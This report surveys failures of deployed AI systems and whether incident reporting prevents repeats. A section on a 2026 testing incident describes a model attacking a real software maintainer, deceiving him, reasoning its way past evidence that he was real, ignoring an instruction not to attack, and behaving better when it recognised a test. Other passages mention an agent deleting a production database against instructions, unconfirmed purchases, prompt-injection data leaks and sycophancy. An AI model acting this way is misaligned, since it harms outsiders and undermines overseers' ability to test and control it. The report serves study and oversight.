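| Pasco's list | No known test | Repeated home visits and fines | The sheriff's office | A lawsuit |
| Detroit face recognition | Finding similar faces | Detectives put the lookalike in a line-up | Detroit police | Court-enforced limits; use continued |
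| ChatGPT in court filings | Writing plausible text | Lawyers needed real cases | The lawyers, by looking up the citations | Nothing, despite fines and suspensions |

The last column includes a death, a lawsuit, a lost permit and budget decisions, but no case in which a system was taken out of use solely because of a poor test result.

### The common claim and five kinds of mismatch

The pattern is that a system did well in development, and someone relied on that result in a setting that differed from development in a way that mattered. A case fits only if both are true.

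Google's eye-screening software and Impact Pro fit the pattern of people relying on a system because it had done well in a test. Pasco's scoring sheet does not, since there is no sign that anyone tested it. Uber's test car is a poor fit because Uber knew the software was unfinished and counted on the operator to catch its mistakes. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* used ChatGPT because they had limited access to a research service, not because it had done well in a test.

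Development and use differed in five main ways:

- The inputs changed. Thai nurses' photographs were often darker than the ones in Google's test sets.
- The target was wrong. Impact Pro predicted spending in place of illness, and Tesla measured torque on the steering wheel in place of attention.
- The institution's own actions shaped the data. Patrols add to the crime records that direct later patrols, and a doctor's antibiotic order raised a patient's sepsis score.
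- A category was missing. Uber's software gave pedestrians a goal only near crosswalks, and Cruise's did not allow for a person under the car.
- People behaved differently around the system. Drivers stopped watching the road, and Detroit detectives went straight from a face match to a line-up.

Some cases involve several of these. Epic's model had the wrong target, learned from doctors' orders, and was then used during a pandemic that was absent from its training records. Waymo's school-bus fault fits none of the five well. An update changed the software while the roads and buses stayed the same, so the taxis' earlier good behaviour was evidence about the previous version.

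### What a larger test set would reveal

An obvious response to doubts about a model is to test it on more data. Whether that helps depends on where the errors come from. Let *f*(*x*) be the model's output for input *x*, let *y* be the recorded answer, and let ℓ be 1 when the two disagree and 0 when they agree. The error in testing is the average over *n* test cases:

*T* = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

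In use, the cases come from another setting, and users care about something else, *z*. For Impact Pro, *y* was spending and *z* was illness. The error in use is the average over all cases in that setting:

*U* = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *z*)]

Now let *A* be the average error over every possible case from the development setting, and *B* the average error in the setting of use, both judged against *y*. Then

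*U* − *T* = (*A* − *T*) + (*B* − *A*) + (*U* − *B*)

Here *A* − *T* is sampling luck, *B* − *A* is the effect of the new setting, and *U* − *B* is the effect of the wrong target.

Suppose a test on 400 cases gives an error of 4%, and the true figure for the development setting is 5%. In use, the error is 12% against the recorded answers and 20% against what users care about. Of the 16-point gap between 4% and 20%, 1 point comes from luck, 7 from the new setting and 8 from the wrong target. Using 40,000 test cases from the same source would shrink the typical sampling error from about 1.1 points to 0.1, but the other 15 points of the gap would remain.

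More data from the same source as the development data can reveal a category missing from the test set if the category is rare in that source rather than absent. If it makes up one case in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including an example, and a test set of 50,000 has more than a 99% chance. But a model that gets every such case wrong adds only 0.01 percentage points to its overall error rate, so someone has to check that category separately to notice the failure.

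The other four mismatches need a different test rather than a larger one. Testing on data from the place where a system will be used would reveal changed inputs. Finding a wrong target requires measuring the real one, as Obermeyer and colleagues did when they counted chronic conditions. Kamran and colleagues showed that doctors' orders influenced Epic's score by discarding every prediction made after such an order.

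The formula may not capture changes in people's behaviour, because *T* and *U* count wrong outputs, not injuries. If drivers stop watching the road, each mistake does more harm even though the software makes no more of them. To detect such changes, someone has to watch people use the system, as Beede and colleagues did in the Thai clinics.

### Underspecification

The same training procedure can produce many different models that do equally well in testing. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls such a procedure *underspecified* and shows that the models can behave very differently in a new setting. A developer usually ships one of them without knowing how the others would have behaved.

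"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" gives the example of forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks. In the standard model, each infected person initially infects β others a day and stays infectious for *D* days, so infections initially grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*. This rate is 0.2 a day when β = 0.3 and *D* = 10, and also when β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. Forecasters can't distinguish these two cases from early case counts, but the model predicts that about 30% of the population will be infectious at the peak in the first case and about 4.5% in the second.

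Something similar happens with neural networks, which start training from random values. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic retinopathy that differed only in the random values at the start of the last stage of training. The networks performed about equally well on the ordinary test set of 3,712 cases. On 287 cases from a type of camera that was absent from training, their AUROCs varied more, and chance would rarely produce such a Large increase (*p* = 0.007). Two of the networks gave almost equally reliable probabilities for each of the four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed for the new one. A developer who saw only the ordinary test results would have had no reason to prefer either network.

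Another of their experiments suggests that this matters much less than the change of setting itself. Fifty image classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, but average accuracy fell to 19.7%. This shared loss of 56 points was far larger than the differences between the models, so picking the best one would have helped very little.

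D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which a model can predict the training data better by using a shortcut, such as relying on the ink marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles. Any model that predicts the training data as well as possible will use these marks, so retraining it from another random start won't help. Epic's reliance on antibiotic orders was a structural failure. The original sepsis model was also a penalised logistic regression, which normally has a single best solution for a given dataset, so random starting values can't explain its errors.

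Among the cases here, underspecification is most plausible for Google's network and for face recognition. It is unconfirmed because the studies of the Thai clinics did not compare retrained versions of the software.

A good result for one version of a model is weak evidence about the next. Each hospital that retrains Epic's revised model on its own records ends up with a different model, which needs its own test. D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which check a specific behaviour that the average score hides. A tester can compare groups of patients, use data from a new source, or change one detail of an input and see whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays.

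### Systems that never worked

Saying that a system failed to transfer to a new setting assumes that it worked in the old one. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that many systems never worked, and that debates about AI ethics usually skip the question of whether they do. The question matters because a product that doesn't work has few benefits to weigh against its harms.

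One study started with more than 800 records from the AIAAIC catalogue and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a reported harm came from a failure of AI or other data-driven technology. It sorted the failures into four groups.

| Group | What goes wrong | Examples they give |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | The data bear no real relation to the prediction, or adequate data don't exist | Predictive policing, by place or by person |
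| Engineering failures | Bad design, careless building or testing, missing safeguards | Epic's sepsis model, Uber's test car, Tesla's Autopilot |
| Failures after deployment | New conditions, deliberate attacks, unplanned uses | Las Vegas police, who used unsuitable pictures in almost half of one year's face-recognition searches |
| Communication failures | False or misleading claims about what the product can do | Amazon's face-recognition service |

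Only the category of failures after deployment closely matches the common claim, and Raji and colleagues put Epic, Uber and Tesla in other categories. Some of their other examples clearly never worked. New York's transit authority continued its face-recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Idaho built a formula to limit disability benefits after throwing out two-thirds of its records because of errors.

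One way to decide between the two accounts is to ask how well the system would have worked in its original setting, judged by what users cared about. Google's software worked by that standard, since it later caught more sight-threatening disease in Thailand than the specialists did. Epic's original model probably never worked as an early warning, because its design relied on billing labels and doctors' orders from the start. Raji and colleagues would count Impact Pro's wrong target as a design failure.

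Their verdict on predictive policing is too strong. They call it practically impossible because accurate data on when and where crimes occur "does not and will never exist". Yet PredPol's robbery and assault forecasts for Plainfield did far better than chance, and people on Chicago's first list were much more likely to be murdered than residents without a criminal record. Murder is also among the crimes that police are least likely to miss. Both systems could predict something, though there is no sign that either made its city safer.

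### Claims that nobody checked

Neither account explains why hospitals and police forces kept paying for systems that performed badly. The organisational explanation is that buyers could not check vendors' claims, or did not want to.

Raji and colleagues describe how this happened with Amazon's face-recognition service. In 2018 the ACLU of Northern California compared members of Congress with a database of police photographs, using the default setting, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. But its own promotional material had used 80% or 85%, and at least one police customer did not know it needed to change the default.

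Several of these failures involved weak checks on a system or on the claims made about it. Hundreds of hospitals turned on Epic's alarm with little independent evidence that it worked. Chicago's police scored almost 400,000 people with a model that its developers had still not given them in 2019. Tesla's marketing contradicted its manual. Uber built its own system, so it had no outside vendor to check, but it also had no safety department to question its engineers.

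Google and Waymo fit this explanation poorly. Google's own researchers helped document what went wrong in Thailand. Waymo had a safety board and published its mileage, but still released the faulty update. So a mismatch can get past a fairly careful organisation, and poor checking mostly determines how long the mismatch lasts and how many people it affects.

The organisational explanation also suggests different remedies. A hospital can't redesign a vendor's model, but it can test the model on last year's patients before turning it on. Raji and colleagues point out that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, can already act against misleading product claims without proving that the company meant to deceive.

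### Selection, hindsight and the systems that coped

This report covers only failures, so the pattern they share is much less informative than it looks. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, 900 of which run under conditions their developers never tested. If 90 of those fail, along with 10 of the other 100, then 90% of the failures involve untested conditions. But the failure rate is 10% in both groups, so the untested conditions made no difference. Almost every real system runs under some untested condition, and a collection of failures can't show whether that makes failure more likely.

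The same objection applies to Raji and colleagues, who kept only records in which the technology had failed. Their 283 cases show that many kinds of failure exist, but they can't be used to estimate what share of AI products don't work.

Hindsight is a separate problem that mainly affects the table's column on who could have known. After a crash, it is easy to forget the many other hazards that engineers worried about but that never happened. The best protection is to look for warnings written before the failure. Google's 2016 paper had already reported what happened when unreadable photographs counted as referrals. Uber's training course included dummies that stood in for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. In 2017, two years before the Key Largo crash, the NTSB urged Tesla to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads. The case that developers could have known is weaker for Impact Pro,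 Cruise and Waymo, because it relies mostly on later investigations.

Some systems worked in a new setting, so a mismatch does not always cause a failure. Duke's Sepsis Watch ranked patients well at another health system, and Waymo's taxis crash less often per mile than human drivers on the same city streets.

Wong and colleagues' test of Epic's two sepsis models on the same patients comes closest to a controlled comparison. The revised model differed in its label, type and local retraining, so the comparison can't show which change made it better. But it does suggest that the original model's poor results were not due only to moving to a new hospital.

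### Language models and agents

A company that sells a sepsis alarm knows what hospitals will use it for. The developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know most of the tasks people will give it, so no test set can represent them all. Building a representative test set is even harder for agents, which choose their own steps.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples of agents that seemed capable in internal assessments and then failed in use. A coding assistant deleted a company's production database against instructions, a web-browsing agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation, and New York City's chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

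Their explanation is that developers measure the wrong thing. The usual score is the share of tasks an agent completes, which does not show whether it would complete the same tasks again. They ran each task several times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs, averaged over all tasks. An agent that always completes one half of the tasks and never the other scores 1, while an agent with a 50% chance on every task scores 0. Both complete 50% of tasks on average, but a user can learn to rely only on the first. Across 15 models released over two years, accuracy rose much more than overall reliability, which also covers how well agents handle faults and judge their own chances of success. The study predates the strongest models of late 2026, so the size of the gap may have changed.

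Many failures in use have little to do with the model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by people who run open-source language models, and traced most of the difficulty to the surrounding software and how people configure and deploy it. Such reports probably over-represent crashes, since a subtly wrong answer is harder to notice.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) studied 150 incidents in products that combine a language model with other components, such as a document search. At one company, a scheduled job changed how the software indexed documents but not how it encoded users' questions. For nine days, until a user complained, the search returned mostly irrelevant documents and the model wrote fluent answers from them. As in the Waymo school bus case, the parts worked individually but failed in combination.

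About half of the 150 incidents were silent, meaning the system passed its routine checks while giving wrong results. Staff took an average of 4.2 days to detect these, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. The real delay is probably longer, because the sample includes only incidents that someone eventually noticed and explained.

The common claim therefore holds for these products if "setting" includes the rest of the software. But it is less useful for diagnosing the failures, because many of the faults are ordinary engineering mistakes that a programmer could fix without changing the model.

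Some teams have responded by using agents mostly in conditions the teams can check. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on 20 interviews and a survey of 306 practitioners, found that teams get reliability more from the design of the whole system than from better algorithms. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which summarises the survey, 68% of the agents ran for at most ten steps before a person had to step in, and 74% of teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

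Incident catalogues can't yet show whether the same pattern explains agents' failures more generally. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of cause: the agent's training and design, its task and tools, and errors in its understanding or decisions. An investigator needs the agent's activity logs and written reasoning to tell these apart, and public databases rarely contain them.

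### The 2026 testing incident

Investigators did have those records for an incident in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether agents could extract protected data from a simulated computer network. To measure the models' full abilities, it gave them internet access and switched off their developers' safety filters.

Agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those runs involved the company's own model, Claude Mythos 5, which was used in 43 runs. In the most serious of the nine, the model tried to get harmful code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

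AISI's decisions closely fit the pattern these failures share. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions did not seem clearly necessary for models trained to behave well.

A simpler mismatch caused four other incidents, described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and they broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. Few of the older cases come with a count of the times when nothing went wrong.

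The same explanation does not seem to fully account for Mythos 5's behaviour, although the model repeatedly stated that the real people it was targeting were part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident offline, adding up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With all 16 added, the model continued the attack in every run they observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

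Missing information about the setting therefore can't be the whole explanation. The model's clearly invalid arguments were also all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues consider this evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it carry on with its task. No earlier case involved anything like it. Uber's software, for example, misclassified Elaine Herzberg but had no tendency to choose labels that let the car keep driving.

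The replays also exposed a weakness in the common practice of testing models by asking them questions. Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in situations where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question's wording. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the contradiction was clear in three models. Still, a developer who relied on the models' answers would have been badly wrong about their actions. AISI (2026) points out that this matters outside testing too, because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

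A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack in these replays. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect this was partly because it more often recognised that it might be under test. They left another model, GPT-6 Astra, out of the comparison because it was too aware of the simulation for its results to be trustworthy. Google's software for reading retinal photographs cannot tell a test from a clinic. If a model can recognise a test and behaves better because of it, the test no longer shows how the model behaves in use, and adding more cases of the same kind will only make the misleading result more precise.

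## Whether recording failures prevents later ones

No published study appears to have measured whether a public catalogue of AI incidents makes later failures less common. Two small studies used the AI Incident Database with software developers and with students. The developers listed more possible harms afterwards and most of the students felt more motivated, but neither study checked whether anyone built a safer product. Hospitals copied incident reporting from aviation long before AI developers did. They have used it to make local improvements but have little evidence of better results for patients. Some newer laws require AI companies to report failures, but it is too early to measure their effects.

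### The steps between a report and a fix

For a recorded failure to prevent another one, someone must report it, and someone with access to the system must investigate and find the cause. The cause must point to a fix that would also help elsewhere. Someone who can change another system must then learn of the fix and be required to make it, for example because a regulator can demand a recall. The fix must also work.

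Suppose 1,000 failures could each happen again somewhere else. People report 80% of them, investigators find the cause of a quarter of those, and 80% of the causes point to a useful fix. A quarter of the fixes reach someone who has to make them, and 80% of those work. This prevents 32 failures. If people reported every failure, the number would rise only to 40. If three-quarters of the fixes reached the right people, it would rise to 96.

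Federal investigators recommended in 2017 that Tesla keep Autopilot off unsuitable roads, but they had no power to require it, and Tesla did not issue a recall until 2023.

A catalogue of failures mainly improves reporting. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, hoped that product managers would look up what had gone wrong with similar systems and voluntarily avoid repeating it, which would make an obligation to do so unnecessary. Publicity could also help, since a company may fix a product to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit.

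### What aviation has besides records

It is hard to say how much record-keeping contributed to the fall in aviation deaths that McGregor cited, because aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control also improved over the same decades.

*The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) describes how airlines handle incident reports. The reports are usually brief, and early ones are often wrong. They are useful mainly for prompting an inquiry. In a typical airline, an independent safety team runs the reporting system and answers directly to the board, so line managers can't suppress bad news or use the reports to punish staff. Managers have to account for the improvements they make after an investigation. Independent national investigators handle the most serious accidents, and had been doing so for decades before airlines set up their reporting systems.

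Macrae's example of success is a defective orange wire in one type of aircraft. Once someone had found it, the whole industry could quickly look for it. Records are much less useful without people to act on them, even in aviation. In 1989 British Airways had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets full of past investigations, and most of the paperwork had only historical value, according to a British health department report that Macrae quotes.

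The lesson of the orange wire is also unusually easy to pass on, because every aircraft of that type has the same wire. The AIID covers many industries, so its lessons are harder to pass on. A hospital that reads about dark photographs in Thai clinics learns to check its own lighting, but a bank learns very little. The comparison with aviation works better for products built on the same language model, because a fault in the model may affect hundreds of companies and a single warning could help them all.

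Such a warning requires someone to find the cause. Crashes on public roads can get a thorough official investigation, as the one in Tempe did. No official investigator had the power to demand the records of Epic's sepsis alarm, so university researchers had to test it on their own hospital's patients. Sometimes even the developer isn't sure of the cause. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues report that the company could only hypothesize that several changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, caused the problem together. They recommend that developers keep logs of what their agents do and give them to investigators on request.

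### What hospitals got from their reports

Hospitals adopted aviation's reporting forms on a large scale. England's national system received 612,414 reports between October 2011 and March 2012, and about 1% of them concerned severe harm or death. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies of such systems published between 1999 and early 2014.

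Eight of the studies compared incident reporting with other ways of finding errors, such as reviewing patients' records, and found no firm evidence that reporting works better. In one English hospital, staff had not reported any of the unplanned transfers to intensive care or unplanned returns to the operating theatre that appeared in the records.

The other 35 studies looked at what changed as a result of reports. Several found real improvements in one place:

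- One team introduced a rule that two people check dispensed drugs, and medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year.
- A cancer department in Chicago added checklists and a pause before each radiation treatment, and significantly fewer patients got the wrong dose or had the wrong part of the body treated.
- An Australian hospital wrote new guidelines for two anaesthetic procedures that had caused problems, and problems with both fell significantly.

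Often, though, nobody measured whether patients were safer after the change. A Swiss intensive care unit for newborns and children redesigned its prescription form and required double checks for certain drugs, but did not report whether this helped. A surgical unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital gave awards to staff who reported hazards, and most of the resulting improvements lasted. Other safety projects were under way at the same time, so the researchers could not tell which one had changed the unit's safety culture.

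Stavropoulou and colleagues conclude that reporting led to some changes in how staff worked, but they found little evidence that it improved outcomes or changed the management problems behind many errors. The evidence for or against a benefit is weak because they chose studies for relevance without screening them for quality, and many were a single department's account of its own project. Reporting is also expensive. They cite an estimate that Britain's system cost the equivalent of 1,184 health service employees filling in forms full time.

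Macrae blames the way health services copied aviation, writing that "we collect too much and do too little." Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents in the English system. A hospital that keeps reporting the same kind of fall is learning little from its reports, however good its reporting is. Macrae would reserve incident reports for serious or surprising events and count common falls some other way.

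The number of reports is also a bad measure of progress. Suppose a hospital makes 100 errors a year and staff report 20 of them. After a safety campaign, the hospital makes 80 errors and staff report half. Reports have doubled to 40, although errors have fallen by a fifth. Reports can also fall because staff get tired of reporting, which makes a dangerous ward appear to improve.

Deepfake scams may be the AIID's version of hospital falls. They were the largest group among its new records in early 2026, and a developer probably learns little from the hundredth fake investment advertisement that was not clear from the tenth. The database's readers are also in a worse position to act than hospital staff, who work where the error happened and can often change the procedure themselves. Hospitals' modest results are therefore a discouraging sign for AI catalogues, though the catalogues have the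 advantage of being open to the public.

### Can developers learn from other people's failures?

*Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) reports the most careful experiment, which tested a tool of the same name. The tool appears beside the window in which someone writes instructions for a language model and shows news articles from the AIID about related incidents. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the product, whom it might affect and how it might harm them.

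The researchers recruited 42 people through Google. Each participant first listed harms that an email summariser could cause. Next they used one of three aids to think about software that detects abusive text: Farsight, a simpler version called Farsight Lite, or a written guide based on existing advice. Fourteen people used each aid. Finally, without any help, participants listed harms that an article summariser could cause.

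| Aid | Average change in harms listed unaided |
|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 |
| Written guide | −0.14 |

The increases for both versions of Farsight were statistically significant. Many participants also said they had started to think about the people who would use a product, whereas before they had thought mostly about its technical faults.

But the experiment can't show what the incident reports contributed, because both versions of the tool included the reports and the suggested harms, while the guide had neither. Participants rated the panel of incidents lower than the tool's other features. Some said the incidents had little to do with their product, and others said the articles took too long to read.

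It is also unclear whether the extra harms were worth listing. Seven raters, four of whom had co-written the paper, scored how likely and how severe each harm was, without knowing which aid the participant had used. The average scores did not change, but the raters agreed so little that a moderate change could easily have gone undetected. Their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement.

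A longer list of harms is useful only if someone acts on it. Uber, for example, knew that pedestrians crossed away from crosswalks but did not design its software for them. Wang and colleagues did not test whether participants changed their products, and the version of Farsight in the study did not help them do so.

The AIID has also served as teaching material. *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness* (Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari, 2023) describes an 80-minute class in which graduate students browsed ten incidents each, then worked in teams to find and submit a new one. Of the 36 students, 30 answered questionnaires before and after the class. Two-thirds said the class had made them more motivated to take the course. After the class, more of them chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value in AI, and fewer chose fairness or privacy.

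This is weak evidence of a lasting effect. The study had no control group, the students had chosen a course on AI and society, and two of the three researchers were teaching it. The students filled in the second questionnaire within three days.

Feffer and colleagues argue that failures recur largely because developers have not heard about earlier ones. They give four pairs of similar failures. Google's software labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, and Meta's labelled Black men as primates in 2021. Microsoft's chatbot repeated hate speech in 2016, and a South Korean company's did something similar in 2020. YouTube recommended violent videos to children, and TikTok later recommended a dangerous "challenge". Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles in 2018 and a stationary roadworks vehicle in 2022.

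Ignorance might explain why one company repeated another's failure, although all of these stories were widely reported. It can't explain Tesla's repeated failures, because the company knew about its own crashes. It also doesn't explain why Detroit's police made another wrongful arrest after Robert Williams's case.

### Turning incidents into tests

A catalogue could help developers more directly by showing them what their tests leave out. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) built one for this purpose in *The Agent Incident Registry*. It covers only AI agents and has 487 records from 2022 to 2026, which they compiled from 602 candidates after merging duplicates. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation, and a second person checked all the records.

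The registry separates failures that harmed someone from demonstrations that a failure was possible, though news stories often call both "incidents". For example, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly harmed a company in July 2025 by deleting its live database. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data, but there was no record of a customer losing any.

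To show how a developer might use the registry, the team compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents. In every InjecAgent case, an attacker has hidden instructions in something the agent reads. The registry contains 92 failures that involved no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. An agent could therefore pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database by mistake.

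This use avoids the main weakness of catalogues, because finding a gap in a test requires only one example, not a reliable count. The team rules out using the registry to estimate failure rates or judge which safeguards work. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on whether a safeguard held. The proportions also depend heavily on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24% involved real harm, but that share rises to 40% when the ten websites that supplied the most records are excluded.

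Kumar and colleagues report using the registry to design their own tests, but they do not report whether agents tested this way fail less often. They work for a company that sells security products for agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

### Do companies respond to publicity?

Companies rarely give a formal public answer to an incident in the AIID. Since 2023, its editors have marked reports in which a developer or deployer responds. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and found 48 with at least one marked report. But most of the marked reports contained reactions from victims or politicians, or comments that a journalist had obtained. Epic, for instance, commented that customers could tailor its sepsis model to their own practice.

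Only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, its chatbot that posted racist messages, and a report from the maker of a security robot that had hit a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies said they would learn and improve, but did not explain what they had learned.

Richards and colleagues accept critics' view that the AIID falls short of its original aim, because news stories seldom contain enough technical detail for a developer to avoid the same mistake. They argue that it is still valuable as a record of how institutions react. Incidents with no identifiable developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with a marked response. Most of them involved deepfakes. In Westfield, New Jersey, students reportedly circulated fake nude images of girls at their high school. Parents organised meetings,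 the police investigated and, with no company to hold responsible, people turned to schools and called on legislators to pass new laws.

The AIID's editors have tried to fill this gap by collecting responses to incidents, because companies could supply details that journalists lack, as software makers do for security flaws. This has not worked well so far, since only 5.8% of incidents added after the effort began have a response.

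A stronger defence of the catalogues is that a prevented failure leaves no record. If a product manager reads about an incident and quietly cancels a risky feature, no researcher will count the failure that was avoided. The AIID is also cheap compared with a national hospital system, since one editor has written more than half of its records, so even a few prevented injuries could justify its cost. These are good reasons to keep the catalogues going, but they aren't evidence that the catalogues prevent failures.

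Two studies from late 2026 looked for companies' reactions in the reports that American companies must file for investors. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) matched 307 AIID incidents to 21 listed companies and examined each company's filings from the 12 months after each incident. Only 4 incidents (1.3%) appeared in a filing, and 3 more appeared indirectly through a legal consequence. For 278 of the others, the filings contained only general warnings about AI. Companies mostly mentioned an incident when it had cost them money or led to official action. Zillow reported an effect of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise.

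*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used three catalogues and found much the same. Companies themselves reported 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. General warnings have become more common. The share of incidents involving a kind of risk that the company had not disclosed before or after fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But when a risk that a company had already warned about came true, the company left the warning unchanged 45% of the time and revised it only in general terms another 44%.

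Neither study shows that the companies did nothing. Filings exist to inform investors, so an incident whose cost is tiny compared with Alphabet's revenue need not appear in them, even if it badly hurt someone. Waymo fixed its school-bus software without needing to tell investors first. But when filings omit an incident, it is harder for outsiders to find out which companies learned from it.

Companies sometimes act after an incident. Allmendinger and colleagues cite Cruise's recall, Snap's new safeguards for its chatbot, and Meta's decision to shut down face recognition on Facebook. They attribute each change to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to the companies' own disclosures. Meta's decision came in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement over privacy.

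In two studies, publicity seems to have changed companies' conduct. Injuries at American mines fell after mine operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. Several AI companies narrowed the gaps in their systems' error rates between groups of people after an independent audit published those gaps. The filings and the audit both named companies and gave figures that could be compared with later results. An entry in the AI Incident Database names the company but usually has no such figure, so neither the company nor its critics can easily show whether it has improved.

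### Reports that the law requires

Unlike a voluntary catalogue, a legal duty to report can capture failures that no journalist noticed and send them to someone who may be able to demand a change.

American road safety has the most developed example. A federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, the vehicle safety regulator, which can also investigate defects and seek recalls. Because these reports are compulsory, Cruise faced a fine and a criminal charge for omitting that its taxi had dragged a pedestrian, even though it had since corrected its account and recalled its taxis.

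This does not show that the order prevents crashes. Cruise was already under pressure from a suspended permit and intense press coverage, so it would probably have changed its software anyway. Requiring companies to report crashes also doesn't reveal dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet caused one, such as Waymo's taxis passing stopped school buses. The Waymo case also showed that a recall may not end the problem.

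The European Union's AI Act applies the same idea to many more products. Under Article 73, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadlines, according to Sidhu and colleagues, are 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for anything else, such as serious harm to health or a breach of fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's draft form, the company first gives the likely cause, then the definitive one in a final report. The company therefore at least has to look for a cause, which a catalogue based on news reports can't require.

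As passed in 2024, the Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for this duty, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems. Even on the original timetable, there has been almost no time to see results.

The European duty excludes near misses, such as the sepsis alert for the dialysis patient. That loses many potential lessons, since near misses may be up to 300 times as common as harmful events, according to research that Stavropoulou and colleagues cite. But including them could bring the authorities the same flood of forms as England's hospitals.

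Allmendinger and colleagues point out that the reports go to the authorities, not the public. A regulator can make one company fix its product, but a rival with the same fault may never hear about it. Companies might disclose more if their reports stay confidential. In aviation, the fix for an orange wire reaches everyone who flies that aircraft. To spread lessons as widely, a confidential system would need some way to publish them without the details.

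California's SB 53 applies only to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. The term covers four kinds of event:

- access to, or theft of, a model's internal data that leads to death or injury
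- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk

The item on deception requires no injury, so California's law is broader than Europe's in this respect. But the item excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. New York's RAISE Act now uses California's definition. An earlier version of the act would have tied incidents to much larger harm, such as 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

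These state laws would have done little about the failures in medicine, driving and policing, which did not involve frontier models. They would probably not have covered the July 2026 testing incident either, because Claude Mythos 5 tried to deceive an outsider rather than its developer, and nobody was hurt.

Several groups want a broader system. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* called for companies in every sector to report incidents to an independent body. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a similar proposal from the Future Society, a non-profit, for a national AI incident database like the federal systems that track problems with aircraft and medical devices. Sidhu and colleagues also favour better reporting, but caution that collecting reports does not reduce risk by itself. Without investigators,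 a national database could easily fill with reports that nobody studies, as British Airways' filing cabinets did.

### A study that could settle the question

A randomised experiment could test whether knowing about past failures is enough to prevent new ones or whether someone also has to be obliged to act. Researchers would recruit several hundred teams building AI products and divide them into three groups. The first group would work as usual. The second would get a short list of past incidents involving similar products. Each team in the third would get the same list and would have to explain in writing, to someone who could delay the launch, how it had dealt with each incident.

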